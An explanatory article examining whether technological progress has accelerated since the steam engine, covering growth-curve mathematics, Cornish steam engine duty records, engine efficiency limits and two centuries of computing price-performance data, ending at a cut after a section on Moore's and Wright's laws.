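# Technological progress since the steam engine and whether it is accelerating

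## What it means for technology to compound or to accelerate

Technological progress is growth in what people can do with a given amount of labour, material and energy. Since the first practical steam engines of the early eighteenth century, machines have replaced muscle in most heavy work, and people in rich countries now live far better than their ancestors did. Income is an indirect measure of this progress. In the United States, income per person has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Over two centuries, that rate multiplies income almost thirtyfold.

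Growth of this kind compounds, meaning that each year's gain builds on earlier gains, as interest does in a savings account. Many writers on technology make the stronger claim that technological capability has compounded at an ever faster rate for two centuries. They infer that a change as large as the Industrial Revolution is likely or even due, and that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably bring it.

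Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes a long arc of exponential progress that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, and it fits Altman's description at every date. At 2% a year, the level 35 years ago was half of today's and the level 35 years from now will be double, whether "today" is in 1850 or 2026, so the steep climb ahead is no sign that the present is special. The newsletter Roots of Progress makes the stronger claim that the percentage rate itself has risen, with the Industrial Revolution opening a regime of faster growth within a "super-exponential trend" that began before the revolution and continued after it.

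### Three meanings of acceleration

In the loosest sense, progress accelerates when each year's step is larger than the last. An account with $100 at 2% interest gains $2 in the first year and about $4 in the thirty-sixth, though the interest rate stays the same. All exponential growth accelerates in this sense, and so does some slower growth. For example, a quantity that grows with the square of time takes larger steps each year while its percentage growth rate falls. Someone living through steady exponential growth would see more new things every decade and might well feel that change was speeding up.

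In a stricter sense, growth accelerates when its percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is superexponential growth, and the bolder claim requires it. For low and stable rates, CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Measuring economic growth* recommends estimating the doubling time as roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, which gives 70 years at 1% and 35 years at 2%. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek distinguish a single permanent increase in the growth rate from a rate that keeps rising. The Industrial Revolution is an example of the first, since it raised world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year. After a single increase, growth is exponential again at the new rate, and the increase alone gives little reason to expect another.

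In the most extreme meaning of "accelerate", a quantity rises so steeply that it would reach infinity at a finite date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In their "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date.

Growth is superexponential if its doubling times keep shrinking, but it reaches infinity at a finite date only if those times have a finite sum. Suppose successive doublings take 60 years, 30, 20, 15, 12 and so on, each one 60 divided by its place in the sequence. The sum of these times has no limit, so the level is finite at every future date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last (60 years, 30, 15, 7.5 and so on), the times add up to 120 years, and the level grows without limit as that date approaches. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence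 Explosions*, argues that a common way of modelling AI progress conflates these two kinds of growth.

Few people who use such models expect any quantity to become infinite. Ord points out that a curve of this kind can describe growth well for a long time and then fail as growth nears some limit, as exponential curves do.

### Four curves over 200 years

One equation covers most of these cases:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

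Here y is the level of whatever is growing, dy/dt is its gain per year, s sets the initial pace and B is how strongly the level affects the growth rate. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to world population in 1960. Roodman later added random shocks and applied it to world output, which gave an estimate for B of about 0.55.

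Let y start at 1 and let s be 0.01, so that growth begins at 1% a year whatever the value of B. With B = −1 the yearly gain is always 0.01, which is additive growth. With B = 0 the growth rate stays at 1%, which is exponential growth. With B = 0.5 the growth rate doubles whenever the level quadruples. The general solution when B is not zero is y = (1 − sBt)^(−1/B), and here it becomes

y = (1 − 0.005t)^(−2)

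The bracket shrinks to zero at year 200, and y goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth.

The equation for an S-curve has an extra term for the limit. A standard form is dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is far below K. The table uses k = 0.03 and K = 10. Each cell gives the level and, in brackets, the growth rate at that moment.

| Year | Additive | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
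|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 1 (2.7%) | 1 (1%) |
| 50 | 1.5 (0.67%) | 1.65 (1%) | 3.3 (2.0%) | 1.78 (1.3%) |
| 100 | 2 (0.5%) | 2.7 (1%) | 6.9 (0.9%) | 4 (2%) |
| 150 | 2.5 (0.4%) | 4.5 (1%) | 9.1 (0.3%) | 16 (4%) |
| 190 | 2.9 (0.34%) | 6.7 (1%) | 9.7 (0.1%) | 400 (20%) |

The exponential and the hyperbola are hard to tell apart for the first fifty years, after which the exponential has reached 1.65 and the hyperbola 1.78. Most of the hyperbola's growth comes in its last few decades. Its first doubling takes 59 years, the next 41, then 29, then 21. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 200 years.

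The S-curve's yearly increases grow until year 73, when its level passes 5. It therefore accelerates in the loosest sense for seven decades, even though its percentage growth rate falls from the first year. That fall is hard to detect early on. After 20 years the S-curve stands at 1.68, compared with 1.72 under constant growth of 2.7%, and a small measurement error would hide the difference.

The exponential and the hyperbola both bend upwards on an ordinary plot, so an upward bend there does little to distinguish them. A logarithmic plot, which uses what CORE Econ calls a ratio scale, gives equal heights to equal ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 takes up as much of the axis as a rise from 200 to 400. The slope of the line is then the growth rate. On this plot, additive growth keeps flattening, exponential growth is a straight line, the S-curve starts almost straight and then levels out, and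 the hyperbola curves upwards and becomes vertical at year 200.

The hyperbola becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows the time left until the curve reaches infinity. In the example, y is 1 with 200 years left, 100 with 20 years left and 10,000 with two years left. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows world output since 10,000 BCE on all three kinds of plot, and the points lie close to a straight line only on this last one. But drawing this plot requires first choosing a date for infinity.

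### Why the scale can decide the answer

All of this assumes that ratios of y are meaningful. Chess ratings show how that assumption can fail. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, a more basic quantity whose ratios give the odds of one player beating another. A gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A chess program that gains 50 points every year is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year, which is exponential. Ord notes that papers have contrasted "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, although the same chess record could also be described as exponential.

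Some quantities are harder to relabel this way because they have a physical unit. An engine that lifts twice as much water per tonne of coal does twice the work with that coal. Capability has no such unit. Even if researchers agreed on a complete ranking of AI systems from least to most capable, they would still have to decide how far apart to place them. By stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others, they could turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line or a hyperbola.

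An infinity at a finite date depends less on the choice of scale than acceleration does. Taking logarithms can turn superexponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, but if a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, on the same date. A scale with a ceiling, however, can remove the infinity. Suppose a machine fails at 20% of its tasks and cuts that share by one percentage point every year. The average number of tasks per failure is 5 at the start, 10 after ten years, 20 after fifteen, 100 after nineteen and infinite after twenty. These numbers follow a hyperbola, yet the machine's reliability has risen from 80% to 100% in equal steps. Ord uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes from the way of measuring.

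### Output and productivity

Economists avoid part of this trouble by adding up the market value of what people produce. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of a country's output of final goods and services in a year. Correcting it for price changes and dividing by the population gives GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for all countries. The International Monetary Fund expects GWP to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, it would double in about 23 years.

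Output can rise because people work more hours or use more machines, with no advance in technology at all. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to take that part out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) gives the figures for American private business outside farming. In 2025 capital input grew by 2.7%. Labour input grew by 1.1%, partly from longer total hours and partly from a more skilled workforce. The Bureau weights each input by its share of total costs, and a weight of about 0.38 on capital reproduces its result:

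0.38 × 2.7% + 0.62 × 1.1% ≈ 1.7%

Output grew by 2.6%. Subtracting the 1.7% leaves 0.9%. The Bureau reports TFP growth of 0.8%, and the difference is due to rounding.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical notes* attribute what remains after the subtraction to technological change, efficiency gains, economies of scale, the movement of resources between uses, and "other factors". TFP is the standard proxy for technology because no better measure covers a whole economy, but it can change without a new invention.

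### Choices behind every test

The choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to be accelerating. According to Roodman's figures, American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If income per person had grown at its long-run rate of 1.7% a year in both decades, growth in total output would have slowed from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%, even though people were getting richer at the same rate. The choice of measure also matters for AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

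It also matters whether a series tracks the frontier (the best performance or highest productivity anywhere) or an average. According to CORE Econ, China's GDP per person grew by 4.5% a year between 1960 and 2010, much faster than America's long-run rate. Much of that growth was catching up, as Chinese firms adopted methods already in use elsewhere. Catching up can make GWP growth accelerate even when the frontier moves no faster than before.

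Whether growth appears to be accelerating also depends on the start date. A single average for China hides the fact that the first doubling after 1960 took 22 years and the second took 13. American TFP growth can correctly be described as slowing or speeding up, depending on the years compared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that it fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, but also that it averaged 1.0% a year in 2019–25, up from 0.6% in 2007–19.

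Even in a well-chosen series, noise can make it hard to tell exponential growth from additive growth, in which productivity rises by equal steps. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), which finds that American productivity has followed a roughly additive pattern, calculates how long an observer must wait to distinguish the two. Suppose productivity starts at 1, with a known trend of 2% a year and errors of about 1% in each reading. After ten years, productivity would be 1.22 under exponential growth and 1.20 under additive growth, a gap only twice the size of a typical error. The observer must therefore wait at least ten years. At 1% growth, which is closer to the recent American rate, the same formula gives twenty years.

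## The efficiency of engines from 1712 to today

The steam engine is a good first test of whether technological progress has accelerated, because its fuel efficiency can be measured in physical units and the record covers three centuries. Efficiency here is the share of the fuel's heat that an engine turns into useful work. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, which pumped water out of mines, managed about 0.5%, according to Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000*. In 2024 a British power station reached 64%. Efficiency therefore grew by an average of 1.6% a year, but very unevenly.

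Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Reheating the cylinder for the next stroke used much of the coal. James Watt's remedy, patented in 1769, was to condense the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot.

### Duty and the Cornish engine reports

The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, needed constant pumping, and their coal came by sea from Wales. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged the mines a third of what they saved on coal by using Watt's engine instead of Newcomen's. To compare engines, Watt introduced a measure called duty, the number of pounds of water an engine raises one foot by burning one bushel of coal. A test of two old engines set the standard for the royalties at a duty of about 7 million, according to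 *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844). The mines later complained that this standard ignored the improvements of the engineer John Smeaton, who had already raised the duty of Newcomen engines by 40–50%.

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers began to publish the duty of their engines every month. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to collect the figures, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued until 1904. The calculation was simple:

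duty = (weight of water × length of stroke × number of strokes) / bushels of coal

An engine that lifted 50,000 pounds of water by 8 feet at each stroke, and made 200,000 strokes in a month on 2,000 bushels of coal, had a duty of 40 million. A locked counter recorded the strokes, but the reporters calculated the weight of water from the size of the pumps, so a half-filled pump counted as full. Tests at the time suggested that the published duties were 4–10% too high, according to *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004), the fullest modern study of the reports. The mines' accounts confirm that the savings were real. At the Dolcoath mine, the yearly coal bill fell from £11,180 in 1811 to £4,593 in 1823, although the mine was running more steam machinery and coal was only a little cheaper.

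### The series and its growth rates

Converting duty to efficiency requires the weight and heat content of a bushel of coal. Pole gives 94 pounds for Welsh coal. Good steam coal holds roughly 14,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat per pound, which is an assumption here, and one BTU is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work. The heat in a bushel is then

94 × 14,000 × 778 ≈ 1,024 million foot-pounds

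A duty of 10 million therefore means an efficiency of about 1%. The table lists the best engine on record at each date. The last row gives the duty equivalent to the efficiency of a gas-fired power station.

| Year | Engine | Duty (millions) | Efficiency | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Best of fifteen Newcomen engines | 7.44 | 0.7% | – |
| 1776 | Watt's engine | 21.6 | 2.1% | 16% |
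| 1798 | Watt-type engine at Herland mine | 27.0 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 1835 | Best Cornish engine | 91.7 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | Keadby 2 power station | 657 | 64.2% | 1.0% |

The 16% annual growth comes from spreading a single invention's gain over seven years. Part of that gain came from Smeaton, whose improved Newcomen engine reached 9.45 million in 1772. Growth then dropped to 1% a year, rose above 3% and went back to 1%, so it has not kept rising.

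Growth was also uneven within the long last period. By about 1890 the best ship engines, which passed steam through three cylinders in turn, burned 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam*. That is an efficiency of about 12%, only a third more than the best Cornish engine of 1835, so growth over those 55 years was about 0.5% a year. Growth then averaged 1.3% a year until 2011, when a plant in Bavaria reached a record 60.75% (*Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant*, 2011). Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists Keadby 2, in Lincolnshire, at 64.18% in May 2024, which puts growth since 2011 at 0.4% a year.

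These comparisons are rough, because duty is based on water lifted, ship engineers measured horsepower and power stations are rated on electricity, but the errors are too small to change the pattern. If the published duty for 1835 was 10% too high and the bushel of 1798 weighed only 84 pounds, the usual figure for Newcastle coal, efficiency would still have grown 2.8% a year between 1798 and 1835.

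### How the choice of engines and dates changes the answer

The series shows an acceleration if it starts in 1776, with growth rising from 1.0% a year before 1798 to 3.4% after it. Starting in 1769 instead includes Watt's jump, which raises the average for 1769–98 to 4.5% and turns the acceleration into a slowdown. The choice of middle date also matters. The best engine in the reports for 1813 had a duty of 26.4 million, slightly below the Herland engine of 1798, so growth was about zero for those fifteen years and then 5.8% a year until 1835.

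Improvement after 1813 was uneven. The best duty rose only from 41.6 million in 1817 to 45.2 million in 1826, when progress could have appeared nearly stalled. The engineer Samuel Grose then insulated cylinders and pipes, and by 1828 the record was 76.8 million.

Average engines followed a different course. Smeaton's fifteen engines averaged 5.59 million in 1769. Pole gives an average of 19.57 million for seventeen Watt engines in 1793, but 15.78 million for a larger group of Cornish engines in 1798, when the Herland engine was reaching 27 million. By 1835 the Cornish average was 47.8 million. The average thus grew by 3.6% a year from 1769 to 1798 and by 3.0% a year from 1798 to 1835, a slight slowdown. Measured from 1793 instead, growth to 1835 was 2.1% a year.

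The gap between the best engines and ordinary ones was even wider outside Cornwall. In 1841 Benjamin Hick, a Lancashire engine builder, was selling low-pressure mill engines that burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Their duty would have been about 13 million, well below that of Watt's 1776 engine.

A calculation error can also exaggerate an acceleration. *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008), an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, states that duty rose by 3.8% a year from 1772 to 1813 and by 8.5% a year from 1814 to 1852. The Open Source Initiative repeated both numbers. Each is the total percentage gain divided by the number of years, which ignores compounding. The article's figures for duty, 10 million at the start, 26 million in the middle and 110 million at the end, give compound rates of 2.3% and 3.9% a year. Compound growth of 8.5% a year would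 have brought the engines of 1852 to an efficiency of 56%, close to that of a modern power station.

The choice of scale can even reverse the result, since progress has accelerated if it is measured by the heat an engine wastes instead of the heat it uses. Waste fell from 99.3% of the fuel's heat in 1769 to 91.0% in 1835, or by 0.13% a year. It fell by 0.5% a year from 1835 to 2024, and by 0.7% a year from 2011 to 2024. Efficiency is the better guide to what an engine does for its owner, because doubling it halves the fuel bill for the same work.

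### Why duty stalled and then surged

Watt's patent is the best-known explanation of the stall. Parliament extended it to 1800, and Watt read it so broadly that it covered almost any improvement on Newcomen's design. Jonathan Hornblower, a Cornish engineer, had patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781 but needed Watt's condenser to get the most out of it. In 1799 the courts upheld Watt's patent, and the owners of rival engines had to settle. Nuvolari concludes that the patent seriously harmed innovation in steam. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine go further, holding that Boulton and Watt's patents and legal tactics delayed the Industrial Revolution "by a couple of decades".

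Several scholars reject this account. *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) attributes the late arrival of high-pressure steam to other causes, including a widespread belief that it was too dangerous. It adds that Watt's patent may even have hastened high-pressure steam, by giving the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick a reason to design an engine the patent didn't cover. *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) uses new archival material to argue that Boulton and Watt went to court reluctantly and were ultimately willing to license their technology.

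Engines did not improve immediately after the patent expired in 1800. The best engine of 1813 was no better than the best of 1798. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that mine owners were so relieved to stop paying royalties that they were content to neglect their engines. If that is right, the surge must have had some cause other than the end of the patent, even if the patent can explain the stall before 1800.

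Nuvolari attributes the improvement to the engine reports and a new way of using steam. In 1812 Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and did not patent it. Such engines let in steam for only the first part of the stroke. The valve then shut and the trapped steam kept expanding, which pushed the piston the rest of the way without using more coal. Engineers did not yet have a theory for working out the best pressure or valve timing, so they learned by comparing the results of the dozens of engines in the reports.

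Rivals had reasons to share what they knew. Investors often held shares in several mines and gained when engines improved across the district. The mines hired engineers job by job, so a high published duty helped an engineer win work. Nuvolari calls this sharing "collective invention", a term he takes from the economist Robert Allen. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when its engineers led the field.

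One case suggests that publicity alone had a large effect. A Boulton and Watt engine at the Stray Park mine had a duty of 16 million when the reports began in 1811. Within three years its duty had doubled to 32 million. Some of this gain must have been recovery from neglect, but the new figure was also well above the old record.

The historian Bridget Howard doubts that the reports were impartial. She thinks they were meant to promote the engines of Arthur Woolf, one of the competing engineers, and some of the reported duties did make his engines look better than they were. Nuvolari replies that a public trial in 1825 found no higher duty for Woolf's two-cylinder engine than for the cheaper single-cylinder one, and that this ended the two-cylinder design's prospects in Cornwall. A reporter working for Woolf would hardly have published that result.

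The effect of the reports is harder to separate from that of local conditions. Coal was expensive in Cornwall, and copper mining was expanding, which gave engineers many new engines to try ideas on. Lancashire was also free of Watt's patent after 1800, but it had no such reports, and its mills kept low-pressure engines until the 1840s. However, Lancashire also had cheap coal, and its mills needed a smooth rotation that high-pressure engines did not easily provide. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the Cornish surge came from sharing data.

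### Ceilings, mistaken and real

On a visit to Cornwall, Watt inspected the Herland engine and had many experiments done on it. He pronounced it perfect and said no further improvement could be expected. Within forty years the best engines achieved more than three times its duty. Watt knew more about steam engines than almost anyone alive, but he was judging the low-pressure design, which was close to its limit.

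The engineer G. H. Palmer made a similar mistake in 1838, this time based on theory. According to Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design*, Palmer calculated that the duty of a steam engine could not exceed 44 million and concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated. The average Cornish engine that year had a duty of 48.7 million. Palmer had relied on the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid and which physicists abandoned around 1850.

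The French engineer Sadi Carnot had already found the true limit in 1824, although he too believed in caloric. An engine draws work from heat as it passes from something hot to something cold, and the two temperatures set the greatest possible efficiency:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

The temperatures must be absolute, measured from −273°C. If steam enters an engine at 100°C (373 degrees absolute) and condenses at 40°C (313), the engine's efficiency cannot exceed 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Steam at 145°C, roughly the temperature in the later Cornish engines, raises the limit to 25%. Gas burning at 1,500°C raises it to 84% if the engine gives off its waste heat at 15°C. Much of the progress since 1835 has come from building machines that can withstand hotter steam or gas.

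Real engines fall well short of Carnot's limit, and for economic reasons they may be less efficient than they could be. By the 1840s the sudden force of high-pressure steam was breaking Cornish pumps and wearing out engines. One local newspaper judged that raising duty above 70 million saved less in fuel than it cost in damage. Best and average duty both declined from the late 1840s, as mining contracted and engineers gave up some efficiency to make their engines last.

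Hartmut Spliethoff, an energy engineer at the Technical University of Munich, puts the practical limit for today's heat-driven power stations at around 65% in *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025). That is an engineering judgement about one kind of machine, as Watt's was, and a better design could overturn it. No design can exceed 100%, because an engine cannot deliver more energy than its fuel contains. Efficiency growing at 1% a year from 64% would reach 100% in about 45 years, or in about 13 years at the Cornish rate of 3.4%. The exponential growth of engine efficiency must therefore end within decades.

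### How S-curves join into a longer curve

Each kind of engine has tended to improve quickly and then level off. Low-pressure steam engines never reached 3% efficiency, and Cornish engines levelled off at around 10%. According to Visualizing Energy, later steam engines reached 25% by the early twentieth century, petrol engines about 30% by the 1950s and gas turbines more than 40% by 2000. Diesel engines reached nearly twice the steam engine's maximum. A combined-cycle plant such as Keadby 2 uses two kinds of engine together. A gas turbine generates electricity, and its hot exhaust boils water for a steam turbine.

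A new type of engine is often less efficient at first than the old type. Karl Benz's petrol engine of 1886 was less than 5% efficient, when good steam engines were above 10%. The first commercial power station, which opened in New York in 1882, turned only about 2.5% of its fuel's heat into electricity. Efficiency grew by 2.3% a year between that station and Keadby 2, more than twice the rate between the Cornish engine of 1835 and Keadby 2.

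Overlapping S-curves can add up to exponential growth if their ceilings rise by a constant factor at regular intervals. For example, if engine types with ceilings of 1%, 3%, 9% and 27% arrived fifty years apart, each type would level off, but the best available efficiency would grow by about 2.2% a year on average. If the types arrived at ever shorter intervals, growth would be superexponential. But the next two ceilings would be 81% and 243%, and efficiency can't exceed 100%. The overall efficiency curve must therefore level off too, forming a larger S-curve.

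Another type, the fuel cell, may already be emerging. It turns the chemical energy of its fuel directly into electricity, without burning the fuel to drive an engine, so Carnot's limit on heat engines does not apply. In 2025 the German company Reverion announced an efficiency of 74.2% from a fuel-cell plant the size of a shipping container. Reverion is aiming for 80%, which would still be only a quarter more than Keadby 2 achieves.

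### Measures without a fixed ceiling

Power, the work an engine does per second, has no limit comparable to the 100% limit on efficiency. In January 2016, a plant in Düsseldorf set records of 603.8 megawatts and about 61.5% efficiency, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Düsseldorf power plant sets performance and efficiency world record*. Keadby 2 holds both later records, with a power of 849 megawatts according to Modern Power Systems. In about eight years, record power rose by 41% and record efficiency by 4%.

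Power has also grown much faster than efficiency over the long run. A typical mill engine of 1841 delivered 40 or 50 horsepower. Keadby 2 is about 23,000 times as powerful as a 50-horsepower engine, which implies growth of 5.6% a year. This compares an ordinary engine with a record-holder, but if the strongest engine of 1841 had been ten times as powerful as the mill engine, the rate would still be 4.3%, about four times the growth rate of efficiency since 1835.

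An engine can be more powerful simply because it is bigger, so power per unit of weight is closer to what engineers mean by progress. For some uses, it also matters more than efficiency. The gas turbine transformed air travel after the 1930s because it delivered more power for its weight than piston engines, and most of that advance would not show up in a record of fuel efficiency alone.

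## Rates of improvement in computing and other technologies

Computing has improved far faster than engines. Its progress can be measured from well before the computer, because clerks and mechanical calculators did the same sums. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of manual calculation at 1, which is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

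Nordhaus estimates the total gain over manual calculation at 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. His detailed figures differ slightly, at 2 trillion for speed, 7 trillion for computing per inflation-adjusted dollar, and 73 trillion for the computing that an hour's wages can buy. Spread evenly over 1850–2006, these gains amount to growth of 20–23% a year.

### A slow century and a sharp break

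The growth was uneven. In 1909 Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, an abacus champion added fifty numbers in 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. Before the Second World War the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil.

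Nordhaus fitted a trend to the price of computing power and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. He reports logarithmic rates, which are lower than ordinary percentages when growth is fast (doubling every year is 69% rather than 100%). The table gives ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
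| 1945–55 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The pre-war rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate test puts the break at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The early data are poor. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines can differ by a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over the 90 years before the war, would change the growth rate by only about 1.2 percentage points, which is too little to explain the jump to 57%.

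### What chaining different tasks can distort

Nordhaus's series uses different measures of computer performance for different periods. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add numbers. For later machines he used instructions per second and formulas that also count memory, and for recent ones he used suites of test programs that include chess, word processing and simulations in quantum physics. Chaining links two measures through machines rated on both. If machine B adds 100 times as fast as machine A, and machine C runs a modern test suite 50 times as fast as machine B, chaining rates C as 5,000 times as fast as A, even though A could never have run the suite.

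The growth rate of a chained index of computer performance depends on the tasks in each test it links. Nordhaus compared two popular tests on the same 30 personal computers in 1998–99. Performance per dollar grew by 27% a year on one and 46% on the other, and the tests' publishers could not explain the difference. Over 1992–2002, one of these tests showed growth of 68% a year, compared with 86% in Nordhaus's own index. Compounded over ten years, that difference leaves one measure 2.7 times as high as the other. None of the tests weights its tasks by economic importance. Chaining can also understate progress, because each test covers only what machines of its time could do and leaves out the value of new capabilities.

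A more awkward problem for judging acceleration is that the measure changes in about 1944, the same year as the break. Two checks suggest that the break and the change of measure both reflect the arrival of electronic computers. The speed of addition alone, which Nordhaus could follow from 1900 to 1978, grew at almost the same rate as his index. He also had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test it was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion times in the chained index.

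The choice of what to price creates a larger discrepancy. From 1969 to 2004, the US government's price index for computers and related equipment implies that a dollar bought about 21% more each year, after general inflation. Nordhaus's figure for almost the same period is 66%. One reason is that computers now do much more than compute. In late 2005, the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218, and most of the rest paid for drives, ports, software and assembly, which had not become cheaper nearly as fast.

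### One break, or a rate that keeps rising?

The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), saw three growth curves in a similar record. Performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. Annual growth rose from 10% to 35% and then 100%, which looks like steady acceleration.

Gray's figures and Nordhaus's agree closely. Gray's first period combines 55 years of near-stagnation with 15 years of growth above 50% a year. Averaging Nordhaus's rates over the same 70 years gives a doubling time of 7.0 years, and averaging them over 1955–85 gives 2.1 years. Gray's orderly sequence comes from where he divided the record. In Nordhaus's shorter periods, the doubling time shrank abruptly in the 1940s, lengthened for thirty years, and shrank again after 1985.

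Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), cite Nordhaus's study and a 2011 study by Béla Nagy and colleagues as evidence that computing has improved superexponentially over long spans. They suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. Superexponential growth is a fair description of the whole record, since growth after 1985 was faster than in any earlier period. But doubling times on a superexponential curve keep shrinking, and the actual ones lengthened for three decades. Nordhaus's emphasis on a single break is also too simple, because his own regression finds a second, highly significant acceleration in 1985. Two jumps with a slowdown between them fit the data better than either a superexponential curve or a single break, but they give little guidance on when a third jump might come.

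### Computing since 2005

Nordhaus's series ends just after a change in how chips improved. Until then manufacturers had raised the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, as they made transistors smaller. Between the 1980s and the early 2000s the typical clock speed in Nordhaus's data grew by more than 30% a year. Heat then limited further increases. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and 6.2 gigahertz in 2024, growth of 2.5% a year. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, as Gray had expected, but the extra processors speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them.

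The speed of the leading supercomputer has grown more slowly since 2006. In the TOP500 ranking, it rose by 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, when IBM's Blue Gene/L led with 281 trillion operations a second. It then rose by an average of 59% a year to November 2025, when El Capitan, in California, led with 1.8 million trillion, about 6,400 times as many. El Capitan does roughly 300 times as much work per unit of energy as Blue Gene/L did, an improvement of about 35% a year. The rest of the gain came from drawing some 20 times as much power.

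Costs seem to have followed a similar course, though the comparison is rough. Nordhaus's figures imply that a Dell personal computer cost about $880 per billion operations per second in 2004. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or around 33 cents for the same computing speed. Computing per dollar therefore grew by about 45% a year before adjusting for inflation and a little under 50% after. That is close to the rate of the 1950s and 1960s, and well below the 84% a year of 1995–2006.

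### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling every year. He later slowed his forecast, and the version most often quoted today is a doubling every two years, or 41% a year. Researchers who study other products use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any cost that falls at a constant percentage rate:

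cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−mt)

Here m is the logarithmic rate of decline. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

cost = a × (total number of units ever made)^(−w)

The constant a sets the scale, and w determines how much each doubling of total production lowers the cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.38 for solar panels. Since 2^(−0.38) is 0.77, the price falls by 23% each time total production doubles.

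Moore's law and Wright's law give identical predictions if total production grows exponentially. If total production grows at a logarithmic rate r, Wright's law implies that cost falls at a logarithmic rate of w × r, where w measures how strongly cost falls as total production rises. For solar panels, w was 0.38 and r was 0.318, so the predicted rate is 0.38 × 0.318 = 0.121. The measured rate was also 0.121, which means prices fell by about 11% a year.

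The two laws make different predictions when the growth rate of production changes. If r for solar panels halved, Wright's law would predict that costs fall by only 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. Wright's law implies that progress slows once a market stops growing exponentially, and that a government can speed it up by buying more. The second implication holds only if production causes costs to fall. The correlation could also arise because people buy more of whatever becomes cheaper, and Lafond and colleagues stress that no one has established the causal link. A later study of American military production in the Second World War, by Lafond and others, attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time.

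### Testing the laws on past data

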